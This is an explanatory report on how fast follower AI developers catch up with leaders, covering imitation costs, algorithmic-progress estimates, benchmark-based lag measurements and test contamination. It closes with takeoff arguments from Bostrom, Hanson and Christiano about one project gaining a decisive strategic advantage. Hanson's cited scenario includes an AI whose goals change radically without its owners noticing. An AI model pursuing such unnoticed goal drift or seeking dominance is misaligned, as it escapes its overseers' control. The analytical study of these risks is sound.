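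The shares allow a rough estimate of what a follower would spend. If it spent the same $480 million as OpenAI on final runs, with MiniMax's ratio of other research to final runs, its total would be $2.1 billion, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's. With Z.ai's ratio, the total would be $3.9 billion, or 78 per cent. Mansfield's average ratio of 0.65 lies between these two percentages, but that hardly confirms the estimates. At the bottom of the range for MiniMax without Hailuo, the follower would spend 50 per cent more than OpenAI. The calculation also assumes that the need for experiments grows in proportion to the final run, which nobody has established.

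Compute isn't the whole cost of developing a model either. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI divides the company's 2025 expenses into $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Outsiders don't know how much of the $4.1 billion went to final training runs. If a tenth did and the rest went to experiments, a follower that skipped the experiments but matched Anthropic's other expenses would spend $6.0 billion instead of $9.7 billion, a cost ratio of 0.62. Excluding the cost of serving customers, the ratio would be 0.47.

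### Why the small totals mislead

MiniMax's research compute cost about 3 per cent as much as OpenAI's, and Z.ai's about 4 per cent. These aren't imitation cost ratios, because the companies were not making equivalent products. OpenAI was developing models at the frontier in 2024, whereas the Chinese companies' models came out later and were less capable, and a large part of MiniMax's budget went on video. Each total also includes work on unreleased models. To estimate a ratio, someone would have to match one of the leader's models with a follower's model that does as well on a broad range of tasks, then trace the research that each needed.

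People often mistake DeepSeek's reported training cost for the full cost of developing its models. In a December 2024 technical report on V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, the company stated that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. Because it is based on a rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid to buy chips.

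DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million in total if its $5.6 million final run took the same share as final runs did at the other three companies. DeepSeek hasn't published the real share.

V3 is usually compared with OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). At that figure, V3 was about 18 times cheaper. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and the cost of training a model to a given level fell throughout that time. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would make the same training run 1.8 times cheaper after 21 months. Better algorithms and data would have to account for the remaining factor of about ten, equivalent to a 3.7-fold cost reduction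 each year.

So V3's low cost may have been normal for its time. By the end of 2024, OpenAI could perhaps have trained a model as good as GPT-4 for a similar amount.

### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Whether 3.7 a year is fast or slow depends on the rate of catch-up algorithmic progress. Estimates of that rate range from about 3 to 60 a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

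Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. They put it at 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

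e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models in three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 alone would give a factor of 20 and the other two a factor of 4 or 5, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

MIRI tracks how the least training compute used to reach at least a given score on an index of ten tests falls over time, which requires no such equation. Repeating this for different scores gives the median of 16 a year and the weighted average of about 60. The yearly factor at individual scores ranges from 2 to about 30,000, but these estimates are very noisy because each is based on only a handful of models.

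One of MIRI's examples is easier to check. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the tests with roughly a tenth as much training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. It also wrote out much more reasoning before answering and cost more to run.

MIRI's method is likely to overstate progress. It always uses the model with the lowest estimated compute, so a single underestimate can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a factor of 200, largely because of wrong entries in the database. Later models are also more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests. One critic suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, but leaving them out only reduced the average to 44 and didn't change the median.

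The method explains much of the disagreement with Ho and colleagues. According to MIRI, Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same approach in an appendix and got a median of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400, but considered it less reliable than their main one. Their exclusion of distilled models from the main estimate matters less, since including them gives a factor of about 5.

The two factors also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' main method measures how fast the algorithms behind frontier models are improving. MIRI measures how fast followers catch up, which could well be faster, since followers can use distillation and know that the goal is possible. MIRI's factor therefore includes some of the savings from imitation. Subtracting all of it from a follower's savings, as if everyone benefited from it equally, would understate how much imitation helps.

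Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a model instead of the compute used to train it. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a profit margin, and adjusted for cheaper chips, better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year. Training efficiency could still be improving much faster, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which makes training cheaper but each answer more expensive.

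The table shows how much a follower would pay to repeat a $100 million final training run at each rate, assuming chip prices don't change.

| Yearly factor | Six months later | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $58 million | $33 million |
| 6 | $41 million | $17 million |
| 16 | $25 million | $6 million |
| 60 | $13 million | $2 million |

Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's overall estimate is 20, with a range of 2 to 200. If the rate is above 3.7, the general fall in costs could account for the whole difference between GPT-4 and V3.

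### The leader gets cheaper training too

When training gets more efficient, a follower can match the leader's old performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the leader can also get better performance for the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect. So if both have the same algorithms and chips, the leader stays ahead.

In Ho and colleagues' equation, a better algorithm raises b for both companies, so the gap between them doesn't change. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute is always 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, behind. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so the follower lags by about eight months. The lag would be ten months with the highest value of k and six months with the lowest.

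The gap closes if the leader can no longer improve. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that recognise handwritten digits, which were over 99 per cent accurate by the early 2000s. Once the leader's program is that accurate, more efficient training helps only those behind.

The gap between leader and follower may also shrink even if performance has no ceiling, depending on how one measures performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the difference in prediction error between state-of-the-art AI systems and those with a fixed budget. Prediction error falls more and more slowly as compute grows. If, hypothetically, error fell with compute to the power of −0.15, the difference in error between two companies whose compute differs by a factor of ten would halve each time both got a hundred times more compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the same two companies would stay equally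 far apart. Which scale matters more depends on whether a small improvement in prediction still lets a model do something new and valuable.

Other considerations favour the leader. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies increasingly keep their improvements secret, so followers don't get them at once. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others. And some improvements are worth more to a company with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to figures Epoch AI takes from the same work, the transformer cut the compute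 needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

Those runs are tiny, and the estimate for modern models extrapolates the trend across another five orders of magnitude. The advantage for large developers could therefore be much smaller than estimated.

### Making up for a tenfold shortage

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that companies with so much less compute probably couldn't match the leaders, even if they invented better methods, copied the leaders' methods and trained on the outputs of the leaders' models.

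A shortage of compute gives engineers a reason to be inventive. DeepSeek developed GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, and a company with small runs can try risky ideas that would be very expensive to test at the leader's scale. But most ideas need testing, which takes compute. Leading companies also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This only suggests that more compute leads to more discoveries, since some of those ideas may not have needed much of it.

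Leaders and followers copy each other. Researchers move between them, and a leader can read the papers and download the models that followers publish. The essay also cites a study of other industries, in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology increased their research by 10 per cent. The study measured market value rather than compute efficiency, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in AI.

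Distillation is the most promising of the three for a follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold gain meant fourfold, a tenfold shortage would act like a 2.5-fold one. By Ho and colleagues' equation, the lag would then fall from eight months to a little over three. The follower would still be behind, but someone judging by the lag in months might not think the shortage mattered much.

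The experiments are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the leader has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for final runs, while the follower has 10 units in all. If distillation cuts the compute needed for final runs by four fifths, the follower needs 2 units for them and has 8 left for all other research, for which the leader used 90. At MiniMax's ratio of other research to final runs, the follower would need about 7 of those 8 units, but at Z.ai's it would need 14. If the amount of other research depends on the model's capabilities rather than on the compute used in its final run, the follower would need 34 units for it even at MiniMax's ratio.

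Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how many experiments a follower needs, and two companies' accounts aren't enough to determine that number. The argument would look wrong if companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute repeatedly matched them on new tests that nobody could have trained for. Even if the argument is right, a follower could overcome a tenfold difference in compute if it made a breakthrough as large as reasoning models and kept it secret for a while.

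China's shortage of chips may worsen or ease. American companies are building data centres worth tens of billions of dollars each, and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and Chinese chipmakers may eventually catch up.

### What a follower needs besides the model

A company that copies a model perfectly may still earn little from it. David Teece argued in 1986 that innovators often lose the profits to firms that own complementary assets, meaning whatever else it takes to turn an invention into a product people buy. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after their patents on the formulations expired, because they have the brands and the distribution.

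Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply this to generative AI. They think patents do little to stop anyone from copying a model, but that secrecy and tacit knowledge help, since choosing the settings for a training run is partly a craft. They expect the lasting advantages to come from six complementary assets:

- computing facilities for training
- the capacity to run models for customers
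- procedures for safety and governance
- tests and measures of performance
- large amounts of training data that aren't public
- feedback from users, which helps to improve the model and so attracts more users

Some of these seem much harder to acquire than others. A follower can use public tests for free, but it can't get a hundred million customers that easily. A large computing facility is also expensive. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices.

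In 2023, a week after Meta began accepting researchers' requests for access to its Llama model, someone leaked the weights online. Within a month, outside developers had made versions that followed instructions better or ran on ordinary devices. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and universities had introduced by the end of the year were based on Llama or its direct descendants. People still went on adopting the leading companies' own models. The leak saved followers the cost of a final training run, but it didn't give them a large group of users or the means to train the next model.

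Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few large companies to control the most capable models, while smaller firms build applications on top of them. They say this could turn out wrong if cheaper training methods made large computing facilities less important, or if one large company gave its models away to weaken its rivals, as Meta was then doing. By April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving towards closed models, though according to Epoch AI it still planned to release open versions eventually. The assets also matter less in some fields. The data for predicting protein structures are mostly public and the users are scientists who can run the software themselves, which may be one reason a university could follow AlphaFold 2 so quickly.

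Customers seem to make it easier for a leader to fund its research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025, while MiniMax spent $2.70 in the first nine months of that year and Z.ai spent $6.80 in the first six. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less in total than Anthropic, but their research was much harder to pay for out of sales, so they depended more on investors. A government that wanted a model for its own use could do without most of these customers, but it would still need the chips and engineers.

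## Measured lags between leading and following AI models

Outsiders can estimate how far a company trails the leader by comparing test scores and release dates, and several groups now do this regularly. Their estimates of the lag run from about six weeks to ten months.

### Dating a match

To measure a lag, an analyst chooses a test, or an index that combines several, and counts the time between a leading model first reaching a given score and a follower reaching it. The widely used Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a score of 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. So Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 after 256 days, or 8.4 months.

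Open-weight models were about five months behind in April 2026. The 8.4-month figure is how long they took to match GPT-5, but the leaders had improved little in the months after GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, which put the frontier above Kimi K2.6's level about five months before Kimi K2.6 appeared. When Kimi K2.6 did appear, it was about six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had already reached 157.7.

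Small differences in scores can also change the date of a match. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had scored 149.94 on 7 April, 0.06 points below GPT-5, whose score could plausibly be anything from 146 to 158.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated this kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores. If the open-weight model beat a leader's model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up with that model. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and eight points on the index.

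That rule favors followers. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Six months also fits the eight-point gap better. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average gap for January 2023 to October 2025 at three months and seven points. The increase to four months is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the newer average covers only five months and a few releases.

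### Is the lag shrinking?

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, thinks open-weight models are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because tests stop distinguishing between good models once they become too easy. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model.

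No open-weight model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1-405B did in July 2024. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview, the first released version of o1, after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to close the gap halves with each era.

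A trend through three points depends heavily on each of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 is used as the starting point instead, the time followers took to catch up fell by less than a third. If the original trend continued and that time halved again, it would be about 2.4 months, less than the three months that Epoch AI imagined for a single training run. Followers could catch up that quickly only if they were already working on the same idea when the leader released its model.

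*How far behind are open models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the trend from 17 tests and about 110 comparisons. For most tests, it sets a threshold every five percentage points and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed it. By this method, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. By spring 2026, it was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers don't have.

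R1 produces some of the shortest lags in the second analysis, at the start of 2025, because it crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. SemiAnalysis reports a much longer time to close the gap with o1-preview. It found that R1 was still 12 points short on a combined score, and counted the gap as closed only when DeepSeek released an improved version in May 2025.

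The lag seems to have shrunk on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier, as Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. Outside cyber tasks, open-weight models lag by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

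### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models and Chinese models, which people often treat as the same group, have different average lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its average lag for open-weight models was three months over most of the same period. Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in those years, and these count as followers in the open-weight series but not in the Chinese one.

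The difference has mattered less since then. *How far behind are open models* finds that counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same lag for most of the period after July 2024, but a notably larger one before it. An average that goes back to 2023 therefore reflects how weak Chinese models were then more than how far behind they are now. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, so they can shorten the Chinese lag without affecting the open-weight one.

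CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best explain which models solved which tasks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The lag is eight months, but the difference in reliability matters a great deal to anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised.

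### The same model with different lags

In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on an index run by Artificial Analysis. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag behind the US frontier on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and got very different results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar calculation for GLM-5.2. The table compares lags for three followers.

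| Follower | Tests | Comparable leading models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's selection | GPT-5 | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 | Clark |
| GLM-5.2 | SemiAnalysis's agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
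| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |

The choice of tests nearly doubles the lag for GLM-5.2 and changes it by a factor of roughly three to four for the other two models. It therefore matters at least as much as any trend over time. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes tests like FrontierMath and gives more weight to tests that distinguish between strong models. However, the score for Kimi K3 was scaling01's own preliminary estimate.

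Kimi K3 was also weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in a web browser, it never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. It still beat GLM-5.2, which UK AISI had placed only 4.3 months behind the frontier on narrower tasks.

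Distillation may explain why Kimi K3's strengths are so uneven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Followers can collect many examples of ordinary programming from a rival's model, but that model's safeguards may block requests for help with cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot probably couldn't have copied through the public service. Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

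### Training for the test

Developers know which public tests their customers and investors look at. They can train a model on similar tasks, or leave the test questions in its training data, and its score will overstate its ability on other tasks. Leaders do this too, but followers may have more reason to, because a high score is the easiest way to get attention.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a public test but further behind on private ones. It solved 90 per cent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond, which is public, while Claude solved 91 per cent. On PortBench, a private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Claude scored 60. On the private version of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, the scores were 46 and 63 per cent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

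Private tests can exaggerate the lag as well. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform slightly worse. This probably didn't affect CAISI, which ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result. Leaders may also have seen more of the supposedly private material. *How far behind are open models* notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath and that evaluators sent ARC tasks to closed models over the internet.

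Private tests also tend to cover different skills from public ones. In that analysis, all three tests of reasoning were private, so open-weight models might do worse on private tests because they are worse at reasoning. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by writing one set of questions, publishing half and keeping the rest secret. If followers' scores fell more than leaders' from the public half to the secret half, the followers must have trained for the public half.

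Even secret test questions resemble other tests more than they resemble everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. Leaders also have more business customers reporting problems from practical use, so the lag in ordinary use may well be longer than the lag on any test.

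### Whether followers become copies

A follower might match the leader's average score by being good at different things. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this in data from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing.

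The difference in overall score between the best model and the tenth best shrank by 53 per cent from July 2024 to September 2026, and the difference between the best and the fiftieth shrank by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so scores converged not only because leading companies released several similar models. A 100-point lead on such a scale means voters prefer the leader's answer roughly 64 per cent of the time.

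To compare strengths, Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall level and each subject's average difficulty from its ratings. The results show where a developer did unusually well or badly relative to its overall level. Of 104 combinations of developer and subject, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always better at creative writing than their overall level would suggest. The other 75 combinations changed sides at least once, and specialisation has decreased in more recent data. Followers therefore seem to have kept some distinct strengths while catching up, but most of these differences have not been consistent.

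Developers also improved most in the subjects where they were furthest behind. A developer that was ten points further behind its best rival in a subject gained 4.8 points more with its next model, after allowing for its usual level in that subject and for general progress. This resembles Nelson and Phelps's model, in which a fixed share of the gap closes each year, but here the share is per release. A developer whose last model happened to be poor will tend to improve more with the next one anyway, although Raman and colleagues found that rating errors couldn't explain the whole effect.

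The difference in votes may be shrinking partly because voters can easily tell a good answer from a bad one but may not notice which of two good answers contains a subtle mistake. If so, models could look increasingly alike on LM Arena while CAISI still finds large differences on hard tasks. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the rankings caused the convergence. Developers might have improved their models' weak subjects anyway because customers complained.

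### Unreleased models and paused training

All of these lags run from one public release to another. If a leader finishes a model *L* months before releasing it and a follower takes *F* months, then

true lag = measured lag + *L* − *F*

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Claude Fable 5, a related model, came out only in June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which makes the delay before Fable 5 about 114 days. If followers released their models as soon as they finished training them, a delay of that length would turn a four-month lag between release dates into a true lag of nearly eight months. Followers have their own delays, though, and outsiders rarely know how long the leader's or the followers'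 delays are.

Such delays distort the trend only if their length changes. A leader that spends more and more time on safety testing will seem to be losing its lead even if its research is as far ahead as ever. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the faster catch-up they found, since OpenAI's delay with GPT-4 was longer than Anthropic's recent one.

A pause in training, unlike a delayed release, can slow the leader's real progress, so a follower may narrow the lag without having learned to copy any faster. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

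The measured lag takes time to reflect a pause by the leader. Suppose the leader stops for one month while a follower six months behind keeps improving at the leader's usual pace. The capability gap shrinks by a sixth during that month, but the measured lag stays at six months because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it stopped. The lag falls to five months only when the follower reaches the level at which the leader paused, six months after the pause began.

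At a lag of four to six months, the pauses of August 2026 should therefore show up in lag figures between about December 2026 and February 2027. The effect may be small, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused only some of their work, and a pause at one company delays the frontier only if no other leader reaches the same capability first. The pauses could also slow followers, if they depend on learning from the leaders' new models.

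### The figures from autumn 2026

Recent news reports differ on whether the gap between US and Chinese models is closing. On 5 October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag might widen to nine months.

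Bloomberg's figure compares scores on LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model got 83.4. When scores are this high, a small difference between them can mean a proportionally larger difference in mistakes. Anthropic's model fell 16.6 points short of a perfect score, about 12 per cent less than DeepSeek's 18.9. On the Artificial Analysis index, Tom's Hardware gives 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28 per cent lower. Part of this gap is new, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models.

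Neither percentage measures a lag, but Tom's Hardware does cite an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average lag for Chinese models since 2023. The nine-month figure is a projection of what the lag might become if American restrictions on renting chips and new defences against distillation hold Chinese companies back.

Rankings go out of date even faster than lags. Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Extrapolations from such snapshots have been inaccurate. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on one index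 and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December, though the company warned against relying on a single test. A week before that date, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

### What a steady lag means

If the lag stays at about six months for several years, followers must be improving as fast as the leader did six months earlier. When the leader is moving quickly, that would be hard to explain if followers had far less money and learned nothing from the leader. But a steady lag doesn't show that following is cheap, because the lag can stay the same even if the leader and the follower both triple their spending every year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag between American and Chinese models has changed little because the ratio of their compute has also changed little.

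The gap in capability can change even when the lag in time stays the same, as the growth models showed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rose by 6 points a year with older kinds of model and by 14 points a year with reasoning models. A follower six months behind would have been 3 points below the leader at the slower pace and 7 points below it at the faster one.

A leader's newest model may go unmatched for longer than the current lag. From the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The same trend lines put Chinese models only about six months behind in July 2026. The 11-month figure is less certain because it depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on Chinese companies keeping up their recent pace.

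The distinction between lag and catch-up time matters for the argument over pauses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Anyone who gave a figure would also need to say whether it meant the lag or the catch-up time, which could be nearly twice as long.

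## Models of a lead when AI does the research

People did most of the research behind the lags described so far. If AI systems take over that work, the leader could use its best model to develop the next one, while a follower would have only a weaker model to use. During a lag of a few months, the leader might then make as much progress as now takes years. How far the follower fell behind would depend on how much its own learning sped up.

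### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "takeoff" for the transition from human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the speed of takeoff largely determines whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to this part of the book, explains that he meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

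Bostrom reasoned from the lags in his list of technology races, which ranged from one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far ahead.

A takeoff of about a year may or may not leave the leader far ahead. In Bostrom's example, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to what he called the crossover, the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader has a superintelligence in month 12, while the follower, still six months behind, depends mainly on human researchers until it reaches the crossover in month 15.

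Progress speeds up after the crossover because of how Bostrom thought about improvement:

rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ difficulty of improvement

Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Growth is exponential if the difficulty of improving the AI stays constant, and faster if the difficulty falls. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, the feedback fades out. Bostrom conceded that nobody knew how the difficulty would change beyond human level.

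The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's takeoff and goes through the same stages six months later. Bostrom agreed that imitation normally helps those behind, but he thought it might stop helping once the gap became too large. He compared the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the riders in front. The leader's newest methods may also not work on the follower's older systems. Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic form of diffusion has a similar effect, because it limits how fast a follower can learn, however much there is to borrow.

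### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could speed up so much more than everyone else. In the scenario he finds implausible, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a small team discovers one big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads it to several related ones. Soon its AI is better than the rest of the world put together at important tasks such as theft or innovation.

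Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, which people improve through many small innovations. In a conversation summarised in notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he pointed to Google, whose advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He expects insights about intelligence to be similarly limited in scope.

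He has also pointed out that better software tools would help other developers too. If these tools speed up other projects nearly as much as the leading one, the leader gains little advantage. A project can keep the benefit to itself by sharing nothing, but then it has nothing to sell.

In a later essay, *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) argues that advances are rarely very large, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long. An advance with all three properties should be rarer still. He puts the probability of his scenario at much less than 1 per cent. But that scenario also includes the AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so the figure isn't his estimate for a long lead alone.

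Broad advances seem to be more common in AI than Hanson expected, since larger language models and reinforcement learning each improved many abilities at once. The evidence so far fits the part of his argument about secrecy better. OpenAI hid the details of o1, but DeepSeek still matched it four months after the announcement.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage makes up for its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He also argued that such a group will usually sell or lease its technology, because technology is more useful when more people use it.

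Leading AI projects have grown a lot since then. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a 200-fold increase from there would meet Christiano's condition. He also allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He thought such an abrupt change was unlikely, partly because others would probably see it coming.

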